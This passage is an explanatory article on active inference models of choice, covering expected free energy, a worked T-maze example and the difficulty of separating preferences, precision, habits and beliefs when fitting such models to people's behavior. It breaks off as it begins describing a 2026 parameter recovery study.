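# Inferring an agent's preferences from its behavior when its beliefs are also unknown

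## How active inference represents beliefs, preferences and choice

An agent's preferences are hard to infer from its behavior when its beliefs are also unknown. A driver who stays close behind the car in front may like short gaps, or may expect the gap to widen within a few seconds and so see no reason to brake. The driver's use of the pedals can look the same in both cases. Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023) gave this example in *An Active Inference Model of Car Following*, where they fitted a model to recorded traffic. They noted that potentially infinitely many combinations of beliefs and preferences would explain the recorded driving equally well.

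Their model belongs to active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience. In this theory, an agent uses an internal model of its surroundings to infer what is going on from what it senses, and it acts so that its future sensations match those that are likely under the model. The agent represents its preferences by assigning a high probability to the observations it wants, and therefore acts to bring them about. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, describe this as an optimism bias, and list applications that include reading, navigation, visual neglect and substance use disorder. The theory appeals to psychiatry researchers partly because it has separate parameters for what a person believes, what the person wants and how consistently the person acts on both, which they can try to estimate from the person's choices.

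### The parts of the model

The version most common in behavioral research divides time into steps. At each step the world is in some hidden state, which the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives an observation and takes an action. For a driver, the hidden state might include whether the car ahead is about to slow down, the observations are the gap and the closing speed, and the actions are degrees of acceleration or braking. A planned sequence of actions is a policy. (In reinforcement learning the same word means a rule for acting in any state.)

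The agent's generative model is its own, possibly wrong, probabilistic account of how hidden states change and produce observations. Schwartenbeck and Friston (2016), in *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry*, explain the model's parts using a T-shaped maze. The agent starts in the middle and has two moves. One of the two upper arms holds a reward, and a cue at the foot of the T indicates which. An agent that enters an upper arm has to stay there.

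Three parts of the model hold beliefs:

- **A** gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. The maze has eight hidden states (four positions, with the reward on the left or the right) and seven possible observations, so A is a table of seven rows and eight columns. At the foot of the T the cue always matches the side of the reward. In the correct arm the reward appears with high probability, though not with certainty.
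- **B** gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. There is one table for each of the four actions. Moving changes the agent's position and never the side of the reward, and no action leads out of an arm.
- **D** is the agent's belief about the state at the start. In the maze it is certain of being in the middle and, without other knowledge, divides its belief evenly between left and right.

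The driver who expects the gap to widen differs from other drivers in B.

Preferences are a separate component of the model, C, a probability distribution over observations in which a higher probability means more desired. Schwartenbeck and Friston gave a reward a log preference of +4, an arm without a reward −4, and every other observation 0. Since e⁴ is about 55, the agent treats a reward as about 55 times as probable a priori as a neutral outcome. Converting these numbers into probabilities that sum to one subtracts the same constant from each log preference, which leaves choices unchanged. The logarithm of C serves the same purpose as a utility function in economics or a reward function in reinforcement learning, and Schwartenbeck and Friston define an outcome's utility as this logarithm. Unlike plain utility maximization, active inference also adds a value for information.

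The preference distribution, C, can include intermediate goals as well as a final one. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, placed simulated agents in a grid world and varied only C. Agents with intermediate goals along the route performed best overall, but they learned less about how their actions changed the world.

### Scoring and choosing a policy

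The agent scores each policy π by its expected free energy, G, where lower is better:

G(π) = − expected log preference − expected information gain

Written out, with a sum over the future steps τ that the policy covers,

G(π) = − Σ_τ Σ_o Q(o_τ | π) ln C(o_τ) − Σ_τ Σ_o Q(o_τ | π) D_KL[ Q(s_τ | o_τ, π) ‖ Q(s_τ | π) ]

Here Q(o_τ | π) is the probability the agent assigns to observing o at step τ if it follows policy π. Q(s_τ | π) is its belief about the hidden state at that step, and Q(s_τ | o_τ, π) is what that belief would be after the observation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL[q ‖ r] = Σ q ln(q/r), measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when the two are identical. Expected information gain is thus the average amount by which an observation would change the agent's belief about the hidden state. If the agent considers two states equally likely,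 an observation that reveals the true one with certainty gives an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69.

*Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) summarizes the order of the calculation. D supplies the starting belief, B predicts the hidden states that would follow each candidate action, A converts those states into observations, and C scores them. Beliefs therefore affect both the expected log preference and the information gain, since each observation's log preference is weighted by how likely the agent thinks that observation is. Many papers instead write G as "risk plus ambiguity". *A concise mathematical description of active inference in discrete time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2025) proves that the two forms are equal.

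Choice then follows the rule

P(π) ∝ E(π) × exp(−γ G(π))

E is the habit prior, a bias towards certain policies that does not depend on their expected results. *Introducing ActiveInference.jl* (Nehrer, Laursen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the agent's preference for policies in the absence of planning. The policy precision γ determines how strongly differences in G affect choice. At γ = 0 the agent acts from habit alone, and as γ grows, the probability that it takes the policy with the lowest G approaches 1. Schwartenbeck and Friston let their agent adjust γ during each trial, starting from a prior with an expected value of 1 (its two hyperparameters, α and β, are both set to 2).

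### Why the agent visits the cue first

Suppose the correct arm delivers its reward nine times in ten, the wrong arm delivers it one time in ten, and the agent has no habits. At the start the agent has no idea which arm is correct, so it expects a reward with probability one half in either. The expected log preference of entering an arm is ½ × 4 + ½ × (−4) = 0. The cue is a neutral outcome, and its expected log preference is also 0.

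Expected information gain breaks the tie in favor of the cue. The cue reveals which side the reward is on, a gain of 0.69 nats. Entering an arm has an expected gain of only 0.37 nats, because the outcome is misleading one time in ten.

| First move | Expected log preference | Expected information gain | G | Probability at γ = 1 | Probability at γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the middle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17% | 4% |
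| Left arm | 0 | 0.37 | −0.37 | 25% | 17% |
| Right arm | 0 | 0.37 | −0.37 | 25% | 17% |
| Cue | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 34% | 62% |

The table scores only the first move. Scoring both moves does not change how the cue and the arm rank, because "cue, then left" and "left, then stay" both end in the left arm, and that last step, evaluated from the start, adds the same amount to each plan's score.

After seeing a cue that points right, the agent is certain of the side and has no information left to gain. The right arm then has an expected log preference of 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 4 = 3.2, and the left arm has −3.2. At γ = 1, the agent now enters the right arm with a probability of 92%.

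van Oostrum and colleagues work through a similar maze in which the correct arm is more reliable (98%) and the preferences are much weaker. Their printed probabilities correspond to log preferences of 3 for a reward, 2 for a neutral outcome and 1 for a loss. The first move goes to the cue with a probability of about 30%, and to each arm with about 27%. After the cue, their agent picks the correct arm only 52% of the time.

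Only curiosity leads these agents to the cue on the first move, because they score the second move with the beliefs they hold at the start. A more far-sighted agent would foresee that it will know the right arm after seeing the cue, and would include the 3.2 it can then expect in its score. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) compares agents that plan this way with simpler ones on the same maze, with a cue that is right 95% of the time. In the version of the maze in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024), the good arm pays $1000 for each time step spent there and the bad arm costs as much. The active inference agent checks the cue first and finishes with $1000 for certain, whereas going straight to an arm and staying there would mean winning or losing $2000 at even odds.

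Whether an agent visits the cue also depends on how unsure it is about where the reward is. *Making the Environment an Informative Place* points out that an agent with no representation of its own uncertainty has no incentive to visit the cue. It goes directly to an arm and misses the reward half the time, at least until it has learned by trial and error. In a simulation from the same paper, an agent that represents its uncertainty visits the cue at first and stops after enough trials. In the calculation above, a little confidence is enough to produce this change. An agent that believes the reward is on the left with probability 0.55 is already almost indifferent between the cue and the left arm. At 0.9, it goes straight to the left arm on 86% of first moves, with γ still at 1.

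### Reasoning back from choices to parameters

So far the calculation has run from parameters to behavior. A researcher studying a real person has to infer the parameters from the behavior, and does so with Bayes' rule, which the agent also uses to interpret its cue. The rule states that the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and the posterior is the probability of the hypothesis given the data. The agent's hypotheses are hidden states. A cue pointing right has a probability of 1 if the reward is on the right and 0 if it is on the left, so an agent that sees this cue becomes certain that the reward is on the right. The researcher's hypotheses are settings of A, B, C, D, E and γ, and the data are the person's choices. Schwartenbeck and Friston call this a meta-Bayesian problem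 because the researcher forms beliefs about a process of belief formation.

More data usually sharpen a posterior, but not always. A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. For example, the preferences in the maze could be +c and −c instead of +4 and −4. If the agent starts with even odds and scores moves as in the table, the two terms cancel at the first move, so every number in the table is the same for any c. A researcher could then learn nothing about how much the agent wants the reward from first moves alone, even from a million of them. The researcher could learn this from moves made after the cue, provided γ is known.

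Two settings of the parameters are observationally equivalent if they predict the same behavior in every situation observed. The likelihood is then the same for both, so only the researcher's prior can favor one of them. In the maze, for example, the confident agent above believes with a probability of 0.9 that the reward is on the left. A second agent thinks both sides are equally likely but likes the left arm itself. Its log preferences are 2.34 higher than the first agent's for anything observed in the left arm, 2.78 lower for anything in the right arm, and 0.37 lower for the cue. When both agents score one move ahead, each of the four first moves has the same G for both agents, and hence the same probability. An observer who sees only first moves therefore cannot tell a belief about the left arm from a liking for it. An observer who also sees what the agents do after a cue that points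 right can distinguish them, because at γ = 1 the first goes right 92% of the time and the second 42%.

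## Fitting preferences and precision to a person's choices

Computational phenotyping describes a person by the parameter values of a model fitted to that person's behavior. For active inference models, the procedure is also called inverse active inference.

### From recorded choices to estimates

The researcher first specifies two models, one inside the other. The inner model, which Schwartenbeck and Friston call subjective, is the one the researcher attributes to the subject. The outer model, which they call objective, is the researcher's own account of the subject's choices. To test a candidate value for the strength of a preference, the researcher has to work out what a subject with a preference of that strength would have believed at every step, and how likely each action would then have been. The researcher has to repeat the inner calculation for every candidate value.

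*On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) splits the outer model into three parts. The task model is an abstract version of the program that runs the experiment. The agent model is a hypothesis about how the subject solves the task. The data model allows the recorded action to differ from what the subject decided, for instance because a finger slipped. The maze model does not model slips separately, so γ has to account for both slips and a lack of confidence.

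The researcher then replays the subject's session through the inner model, feeding it the subject's observations in order and making it take the subject's actions in place of its own. The actions must match because later observations depend on earlier actions. For example, only a subject who went to the cue knows which way it pointed. At each step, the researcher records the probability that the model assigned to the action the subject took.

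The log likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. Suppose the person goes to the cue, sees it point right and enters the right arm. With log preferences of ±4 and γ = 1, the agent from the previous section makes the first move with a probability of 34% and the second with 92%, so the trial contributes ln 0.34 + ln 0.92 = −1.16. With γ = 4, the probabilities are 62% and almost 100%, and the contribution is −0.47, so the higher precision fits this trial better. If the person had gone back to the middle after seeing the cue, the contributions would have been −4.36 at γ = 1 and −13.27 at γ = 4, because an agent with high precision almost never does that. One such trial would cancel the advantage that γ = 4 gains from about thirteen trials like the first.

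The researcher then adds a prior on the free parameters, θ:

ln P(θ | data) = Σ_t ln P(a_t | o_1, …, o_t, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, θ) + ln P(θ) + constant

Here a_t is the subject's action at step t and o_t is the observation before it. Schwartenbeck and Friston used priors with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/16. Their software estimates the logarithm of a multiplier on the value that the researcher wrote into the model. A mean of 0 therefore corresponds to that value, and about 95% of the prior probability lies between 0.6 and 1.6 times it. These are called shrinkage priors because they pull estimates towards the prior mean, which helps prevent overfitting when the record of choices is short.

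In *Cognitive effort and active inference* (2023), Parr, Holmes and colleagues point out that when only the prior can decide between parameter settings, the fit does not always return the one that produced the data. They simulated the Stroop task, in which people name the ink color of a word that may spell a different color, and estimated a preference for being correct and a habit of reading the word. Their likelihood included response times as well as choices. Across 25 simulated data sets, choices alone moved the researchers' beliefs about the two parameters by 11.7 to 64.7 nats, and response times alone moved them by 0.3 to 9.2 nats. They also warn that the task is useful for this purpose only if people make some errors, because any sufficiently strong preference for being correct would explain a perfect score.

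Once the prior is set, a search algorithm looks for the parameter values with the highest posterior probability. SPM, the Matlab package that Schwartenbeck and Friston used, does this with variational Laplace, which also approximates the posterior around its peak with a normal distribution. The output includes the estimates, their uncertainty and how strongly their errors are correlated. The main alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many samples from the posterior. Nehrer and colleagues describe it as slower, but free of assumptions about the posterior's shape.

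Most studies compare groups, such as patients and healthy volunteers. A hierarchical model treats each person's parameter as the sum of a group mean, a group difference and individual variation, and accounts for the uncertainty in each individual estimate. Smith teaches a simpler method in the course outline *Active inference*, where the individual estimates are predictors in an ordinary between-subjects analysis. Cross-validation then tests whether the result generalizes to new people. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the researcher estimates the group difference from everyone except one person, predicts that person's group from their parameters, and repeats this for each person.

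### A simulated study of two groups

Schwartenbeck and Friston demonstrated the whole sequence on simulated data. Their agent completed 128 trials of the maze, with the reward on a random side each time. They then fitted two parameters to its choices, one for the preferences and one for β, a hyperparameter of the prior on precision. A larger β means a lower expected γ. The search converged at the 13th iteration. Both estimates were somewhat closer to the prior mean than the true values were, as expected from shrinkage. Researchers can use the same kind of simulation to work out how many trials the task needs before they test any subjects.

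Schwartenbeck and Friston simulated two groups of eight subjects. The groups differed by one quarter in β, and individuals varied around their group's value with a standard deviation of 0.135. They fitted each subject separately, and a t test on the estimates showed a clear difference between the groups (t = 6.627, p < 0.001). The hierarchical model correctly estimated the difference at about one quarter. It divided nearly all the posterior probability between two accounts, both of which included a group difference. When they repeated the simulation with no difference between the groups, the account with no group effects received a probability of about 0.7, and those with a group difference less than 0.1. This result is positive evidence that the groups did not differ, which a t test could not have provided. In leave-one-out cross-validation, β also identified each left-out subject's group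 with high confidence.

These results show that the software works and that 128 trials and sixteen subjects are enough to detect a difference of this size. The difference was deliberately large, nearly twice the spread within each group. More importantly, the same model generated and fitted the choices, so every simulated subject had exactly the A, B, D and choice rule that the fitting program assumed. This kind of test, called parameter recovery, can reveal that the task does not determine a parameter even when the model is right, but it cannot show whether real people use such a model, or what the estimates would mean if they did not.

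The groups also differed in the average reward they collected, and Schwartenbeck and Friston note that the fit identified the underlying cause of this difference. They consider this important because inferring causes from behavior is "usually ill posed and can have many solutions". In real data, though, a group could also earn less because its members care less about the reward or misunderstand the cue, and the simulation included neither kind of subject.

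### What the researcher holds fixed

Schwartenbeck and Friston write that A and B can specify nearly every experiment, while preferences, C, characterize the subject. A researcher who follows this convention copies A and B from the design of the experiment and estimates only the subject's preferences and precision. In doing so, the researcher assumes that the subject understands the task as the experimenter does.

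The same paper states that "the only things one can infer about a subject are their prior beliefs". The two statements are compatible, because active inference counts preferences and expectations about precision as prior beliefs. But the subject's beliefs about how the maze works are prior beliefs too, and Schwartenbeck and Friston suggest that psychiatric conditions may stem from abnormal beliefs about the world. The theory doesn't require A and B to be the same for everyone. Fixing them is a practical choice that makes an ill-posed problem easier by reducing the number of unknowns. But once they are fixed, any difference in how people understand the task has to appear as a difference in something else, such as preferences or precision.

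Suppose a subject in the maze example has log preferences of ±4 and γ = 1, but believes that the correct arm pays out 70% of the time and the wrong arm 30%, when the true figures are 90% and 10%. After a cue that points right, the expected log preference of the right arm is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.6, compared with 3.2 for a subject who knows the true figures. The subject goes right 69% of the time. A researcher who fixes A at the true figures, and knows γ, can reproduce the 69% only with log preferences of ±2. The model then fits these choices perfectly, but the researcher wrongly concludes that the subject cares half as much about the reward as he or she actually does.

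Experimenters can reduce this risk by explaining the task well. Ostwald and colleagues recommend telling participants about the task features that the agent model relies on. For example, if the modeled agent learns the probability of a reward, participants should know that rewards are probabilistic, but not the exact probability. Instructions and practice trials make the assumption more plausible, but they don't guarantee that participants believe the experimenter. The assumption is hardest to defend in studies of conditions such as psychosis, where unusual beliefs may be part of the illness.

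*Context Dependent Risk Aversion A Model Based Approach* modeled both people's goals and their internal representations of how a sequential decision task worked. People differed strikingly in how they adapted their risk-taking to the context, and the paper attributed this to differences in both their goals and their representations.

### Which parameters users leave free

Smith, Friston and Whyte (2022), in *A step-by-step tutorial on active inference and its application to empirical data*, show researchers how to build such models and fit them in Matlab. Their example is a game in which the player can take a hint before choosing, but a win after the hint is worth only half as much. The fitting program in the accompanying *Active Inference Tutorial Scripts* has settings for six parameters, and the user picks which of them to estimate:

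| Parameter | What it controls | Center of the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Action precision | How closely the next action follows the agent's evaluation of its policies | 16 |
| β | Expected policy precision (a higher β means a lower γ) | 1 |
| Loss aversion | How strongly the agent dislikes losing | 1 |
| Risk-seeking | How strongly the agent prefers winning | 5 |
| Learning rate | How much each new observation changes the agent's beliefs | 0.5 |
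| Forgetting rate | How quickly earlier experience loses its influence | 0.5 |

The program estimates the first four as logarithms, which keeps them positive, and transforms the two rates so that they stay between 0 and 1. The prior variance on these transformed scales is 1/4, four times what Schwartenbeck and Friston used, so the prior constrains the estimates less.

Of the six parameters in the standard fitting options, two concern preferences, two concern consistency and two concern the speed of learning. None represents a belief about how the game works, such as how often the hint is right. However, the simulation code in the same collection can represent a subject who misunderstands the game, by giving the agent false beliefs about the hint's accuracy and about which option is likely to be better.

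Nehrer and colleagues wrote their package for the programming language Julia because the other active inference libraries mostly supported only simulation, and the Matlab tutorial supported only variational Laplace. Their worked example and the one in ComputationalPsychiatry's *Model Fitting*, the package's current documentation, both estimate action precision alone. Nehrer and colleagues simulated two groups of five agents in the maze for 300 time steps each, with mean action precisions of 8 and 24. They report that the estimates captured the group difference and recovered individual values fairly well. This is hard to reconcile with some of the details, since the prior excluded values above 20 and the printed estimates for four of the ten agents range from 3.0 to 8.9. They also note a limit on any measure of consistency, which is that once an agent is almost perfectly consistent, raising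 its precision further does not change its behavior, so no amount of data can reveal the exact value.

Studies of real participants often fit more parameters at once. *Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference* estimated four for each person from choices and response times. Two of them, c and e, scale the preference for a correct answer and the strength of a habit, as in the Stroop simulation of Parr and colleagues.

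*Fitting the parameters of active inference agents performing in the T-Maze environment*, a tutorial for the Python library pymdp, fits a belief instead of a preference. The only free parameter is the agent's belief about how often the correct arm gives a reward, which is part of A. The tutorial fixes the strength of preference at 1.2 and the agent's initial belief at even odds, and a comment in the code calls this a "constrained recoverable setup". With ten simulated agents, each playing 100 blocks of five steps, the correlation between true and estimated beliefs was 0.91.

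This convention would give the right answer for the subject who believed in a 70% payout, provided the researcher fixed the log preferences at ±4. It would fail for a subject who knows the true payout and has log preferences of only ±2. That subject also goes right 69% of the time after the cue, so the researcher would wrongly infer a belief in a 70% payout. Both conventions can pass a recovery test, because the fixed values in such a test are correct by construction.

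### Comparing fitted models

A researcher who doubts a fixed assumption can fit a second model without it and compare the two. The usual standard is the model evidence, the probability of the observed choices averaged over the model's prior:

P(y | m) = ∫ P(y | θ, m) P(θ | m) dθ

Here y stands for the choices and m for the model. A model with many free parameters can usually fit the choices more closely at its best setting. But its prior also covers many settings that fit badly, and these lower the average. An extra parameter therefore raises the evidence only if it improves the fit enough to offset this loss. The integral rarely has an exact solution, so researchers approximate it, for example with variational Laplace, which produces an estimate as a by-product of fitting. Researchers can also compare models by fitting each one to part of the data and scoring its predictions for the rest.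 Schwartenbeck and Friston consider comparing evidence more efficient, because it uses all the data, and testing predictions more robust to wrong assumptions.

The competing models can differ in almost anything. Schwartenbeck and Friston suggest testing whether patients adjust their precision during a trial at all, or whether they represent wins and losses separately. Other comparisons test active inference against a rival theory. *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* fitted both active inference and reinforcement learning models to the choices of 25 people, who repeatedly picked between two options with uncertain rewards. Active inference had the higher model evidence. This supports the general form of the model, including its term for the value of information, over the alternatives tested, but it does not validate the individual parameter estimates.

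Ostwald and colleagues recommend checking the model comparison by simulation. In a model recovery test, the researcher generates choices from each candidate model and checks whether the comparison picks the model that produced them. For groups, they use a measure that combines the evidence across participants and allows for the possibility that the candidates describe people equally well.

A comparison can distinguish two models only to the extent that they predict different choices. For the subject who believes in a 70% payout, one model fixes A at the true figures and estimates log preferences of ±2. The other, which is correct, fixes the log preferences at ±4 and estimates a payout of 70%. Both predict the same choices after the cue. Their predictions for first moves differ slightly, because an arm that pays out less reliably also reveals less about where the reward is. The correct model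 predicts a visit to the cue on 39% of first moves, and the other predicts 34%. Over 128 trials, the expected difference in log likelihood from first moves is about 1.3, or odds of less than 4 to 1 in favor of the correct model.

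## Parameters that offset one another within the model

The choice rule shows when two settings of the parameters are observationally equivalent. For two options, the log odds of choosing the first are

ln [P(1) / P(2)] = h + γ (c Δu + Δi)

Here h is the logarithm of the ratio between the two options' habit priors, and Δi is the difference in their expected information gain. The preference strength c is the log preference for a reward, counting no reward as 0. (On this scale, the maze agent with log preferences of +4 and −4 has c = 8.) Δu is the difference in the probability of reward that the person expects from the two options. If a person faces the same choice repeatedly, an observer can learn only one number from the record, the log odds, but the right-hand side has several unknowns.

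### Strong preferences or consistent choices

When the options offer equal information and the person has no habit, the log odds are γcΔu. If Δu = 0.5, a person with γ = 1 and c = 4 has log odds of 2, as does a person with γ = 2 and c = 2. Both choose the better option 88% of the time, and their choice probabilities also match at every other value of Δu. Such choices determine only the product γc, so a researcher cannot tell a person who strongly wants the reward but chooses erratically from one who wants it half as much and chooses more consistently.

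Reinforcement learning models have the same problem. In *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, van Maanen and Miletić (2020) show that researchers cannot use choices to separate how much a person values a point from the inverse temperature, the counterpart of γ, unless they fix one of the two. The learning rate is identifiable either way. *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI* cites several studies in which people with depression had a smaller subjective reward, and notes that choice randomness has an equivalent effect on behavior. A low estimate of a patient's reward sensitivity could therefore mean that their choices are noisier.

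Researchers usually fix one of the two parameters at the same value for everyone so that they can estimate the other, but their conclusions can depend on which one they fix. Van Maanen and Miletić showed this with a model of how people detect a signal in noise. They simulated 20 people, with 200 trials each, whose threshold for reporting a signal depended on an outside factor. When they fixed the spread of the noise, the factor correlated strongly with the estimated threshold, which was correct. When they fixed the strength of the signal instead, the factor correlated most strongly with the estimated spread of the noise.

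Active inference makes it possible to separate c from γ, because information gain enters the score without being multiplied by c. If the better option also has an information advantage of 0.3, the log odds are 1 × (4 × 0.5 + 0.3) = 2.3 for the first person and 2 × (2 × 0.5 + 0.3) = 2.6 for the second. The first now chooses it 91% of the time and the second 93%. Observing this one choice repeatedly is still not enough to determine both parameters, since γ = 2 and c = 1.7 also give 2.3. The researcher needs choices that mix reward and information in different proportions.

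In the T-shaped maze, an agent with γ = 1 and log preferences of ±4 behaves the same after the cue as one with γ = 2 and log preferences of ±2. There is nothing left to learn at that point, and both enter the indicated arm 92% of the time. They differ on first moves, where the preference terms cancel. The agent with γ = 1 visits the cue 34% of the time, and the agent with γ = 2 visits it 44% of the time. Over 128 trials, this difference gives expected odds of about 30 to 1 in favor of the correct parameter values. This helps explain why Schwartenbeck and Friston could recover both a preference and a precision parameter from a record of that length.

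The separation depends on assuming that everyone gives information gain a weight of exactly 1. If curiosity also varies between people, with a weight k, then γ = 2, c = 2 and k = 1 predict the same choices as γ = 1, c = 4 and k = 2 in every situation. The preference parameter in *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) is explicitly relative, measuring how much a person favors reward over new information. There is good evidence that people seek information. *Human visual exploration reduces uncertainty about the sensed world* (Mirza, Adams and colleagues, 2018) fitted the eye movements of 22 people who uncovered parts of a picture to work out its category. For every participant, the model with information gain had more evidence than the one without it. This supports including the term, but it does not show that its weight is the same for everyone.

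### Preference or habit

A habit adds a constant to the log odds, whatever the payoffs. If the payoffs never vary, the preference term γcΔu is also constant, and the choices show only the sum of the two terms. The three people in this table all have γ = 1 and first face options with Δu = 0.5. The last two columns show what they would do if Δu doubled or changed sign.

| Preference c | Habit h | Chooses option 1 at Δu = 0.5 | At Δu = 1 | At Δu = −0.5 |
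|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 88% | 98% | 12% |
| 2 | 1 | 88% | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 88% | 88% |

The third person does not care about the reward, but an observer can see this only when the payoffs change. Two different values of Δu are enough to separate h from the product γc, but not γ from c.

If a model has no habit term, its other parameters must absorb the effects of habit. *Revealing human sensitivity to a latent temporal structure of changes* estimated choice precision and outcome preferences for people who could pay attention to an informative cue instead of trying for a gain. According to the estimates, the 29 people who never chose the informative option preferred losses to informative cues. They could have made the same choices because they habitually ignored that option or believed the cues didn't help.

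In their simulated Stroop task, Parr and colleagues also tested how well a fit can separate the preference for being correct from the habit of reading the word. Each of the 25 simulated subjects had a different combination of preference strength and habit strength, and all saw the same sequence of words. The estimated parameters, **c** for the preference and **e** for the habit, are logarithms of multipliers on the standard values.

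The fit generally recovered the preference parameter very well. The true value of the habit parameter mostly lay outside the 90% credible interval, with some improvement in the last ten data sets, but subjects with stronger habits still received higher habit estimates. The fit recovered the difference between the two parameters much more reliably than the habit parameter.

Raising the preference and habit parameters together hardly changes behavior, because their effects on the choice rule nearly cancel. At the standard settings, when a subject is sure of the instruction, the preference adds 2 to the log odds of attending to the color and the habit subtracts 1.7. Raising the preference parameter by 0.1 adds another 0.21, and raising the habit parameter by 0.1 subtracts another 0.18. Since the parameters are logarithms, their difference is the logarithm of a ratio, which measures the strength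 of the preference relative to the habit.

Parr and colleagues also conclude that where an estimate was poor, the fit had found a simpler combination of parameters that generates the same data. They suggest that a single parameter, motivation relative to demand, may be enough to describe performance on the task. They are still encouraged that the preference was recovered well and the ranking of the habits was preserved. Response times offer some further help because they depended on the interaction between the two parameters, whereas the researchers found no convincing evidence of such an interaction in accuracy. But the habit result is a warning for anyone using the method on patients, because the credible intervals usually missed the true value and so gave a false impression of certainty. An absolute estimate of one patient's habit would have been wrong in most of these cases.

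### Preference or belief

Now consider two arms, one of which the person already knows to be better. The person believes that the better arm pays out with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. There is nothing left to learn and no habit, so the log odds of choosing the better arm are

γc (2p − 1)

With γ = 1, a person with c = 4 who believes p = 0.75 has the same log odds, 2, as a person with c = 2.5 who believes p = 0.9. In general, any belief above one half fits the same choices if c = 2 / (2p − 1). Someone who thinks the better arm pays out 60% of the time would need c = 10, and someone who thinks it always pays would need c = 2. The choices therefore put a lower limit of 2 on the preference c, but no upper limit. If γ is also unknown, the lower limit disappears too.

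Changing the size of the prize exposes a habit, but it does not separate belief from preference. If a larger prize doubles c for both people, the log odds become 4 for both. Belief multiplies preference at every prize size, so a proportionally stronger preference can always offset a weaker belief. This is an instance of a general theorem about one-off choices.

The two people do choose differently once they have to find out which arm is better. If both start with even odds and win once on the left, the first becomes 75% sure that the left arm is better, and the second becomes 90% sure. Their log odds of choosing left again are 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 and 2.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.6, or probabilities of 73% and 83%. They differ because the belief enters the calculation twice, through what the person concludes from the win and what the person expects from the arm, while the preference enters only once.

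Some models fitted to human behavior rely on this. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* estimates each participant's initial belief about the probability of reward, along with a preference weight and a reliance on habit. The initial belief has the same weight as two observed outcomes. Experience soon outweighs it, so much of the information about it comes from the early trials, although later trials provide some too because the model lets beliefs drift back towards their starting values.

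Learning also makes beliefs depend on preferences. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) simulated an agent with bodily needs to meet and varied either how precisely its sensations indicated its bodily state or how strongly it preferred certain states. Changing the preference altered what the agent learned about its sensations, even though preferences do not appear in the learning rule. An agent committed to relieving one need visits fewer bodily states, so its beliefs about the rarely visited ones change little. Two agents that differ only in their preferences could therefore end an experiment with different beliefs.

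### Exact ambiguity and too little data

A parameter can be hard to estimate for two reasons. One is an exact ambiguity, such as the one between γ and c when there is no information to gain, which more data of the same kind cannot resolve. The other is weak estimation, where the likelihood has a single peak but falls off slowly around it. For two people with log odds of 2.3 and 2.6, 128 choices of this kind give expected odds of only about 3 to 2 in favor of the correct setting, and reaching 20 to 1 takes nearly 900.

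Researchers can tell an exact ambiguity from one caused by limited data by repeating a recovery test with longer simulated records, because more data would not remove an exact ambiguity. *Parameter identifiability in evidence-accumulation models* ran this test on the diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary. When simulated subjects made few errors, the fit overestimated both the speed of accumulation and the distance to the boundary. The overestimates were much smaller with 1,200 trials than with 150, so the ambiguity was not exact.

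The posterior covariance is another check, since it shows whether the errors in two estimates are correlated. Suppose a researcher gives ln γ and ln c independent normal priors with the variance that Schwartenbeck and Friston used, 1/16. If choices reveal only the product γc, an unlimited number of them would determine the sum of the two logarithms exactly, and the posterior correlation between the logarithms would be −1. The standard deviation of each would still shrink from 0.25 to 0.18, because knowing the sum rules out some extreme values. A posterior narrower than the prior therefore does not prove that the data can separate a parameter from the others.

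Recovery tests can mislead in a similar way. If the researcher draws many simulated subjects from these priors and fits each one, the true and estimated values of ln γ will correlate at 0.71, although the data don't determine how to divide the product. If preferences vary twice as much between subjects as precision does, and the prior reflects this, the correlations will be 0.89 for preference and 0.45 for precision, because the fit attributes most of the variation to the parameter that usually varies more. A stricter test simulates subjects whose parameters offset one another, such as γ = 1 with c = 4 and γ = 2 with c = 2, and checks whether the estimates differ.

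Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues (2026) provide a real example in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*. Their participants rated rewards, punishments and efforts and chose between them. The model gives each item a hidden value and each of three tasks a slope that converts values into responses. As the researchers point out, multiplying all the values by a number and dividing all the slopes by the same number leaves the predicted behavior unchanged. In 1,000 simulated participants, the correlations between true and recovered slopes were 0.91, 0.57 and 0.04. For the average values of rewards, punishments and efforts, the correlations were 0.88 to 0.91. The scale of these values must have come from the prior, which centers rewards on 5 and punishments and efforts on −5, because behavior cannot determine it. The researchers advise against interpreting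 the slopes. Comparisons between the three kinds of item are safer, because all three share the same slopes.

Which correlation a researcher checks also matters. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* examined a possible trade-off between a tendency to repeat choices and the inverse temperature. The estimates did not correlate significantly across participants, and recovery was good, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.98. The recovery result is more useful, because a correlation across participants could arise if people who repeat themselves are also more consistent. The posterior covariance within one person's fit, in contrast, reflects only how well the parameters can be separated using that person's data. Mirza and colleagues inspected this covariance in a model that left precision, habit and two preferences free. They also simulated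 new data from a few participants' estimates and recovered plausible values.

### A recovery study with mixed results

Poschl (2026), in *Active inference with reusable state-dependent value profiles*, tested both parameter recovery and model recovery. The simulated agents chose between two arms and could ask for a hint that was right 85% of the time. In stable periods, the better arm gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. In volatile periods, the rates were 70% and 30%, and the better arm switched every ten trials. The agents had to infer which kind of period they were in.

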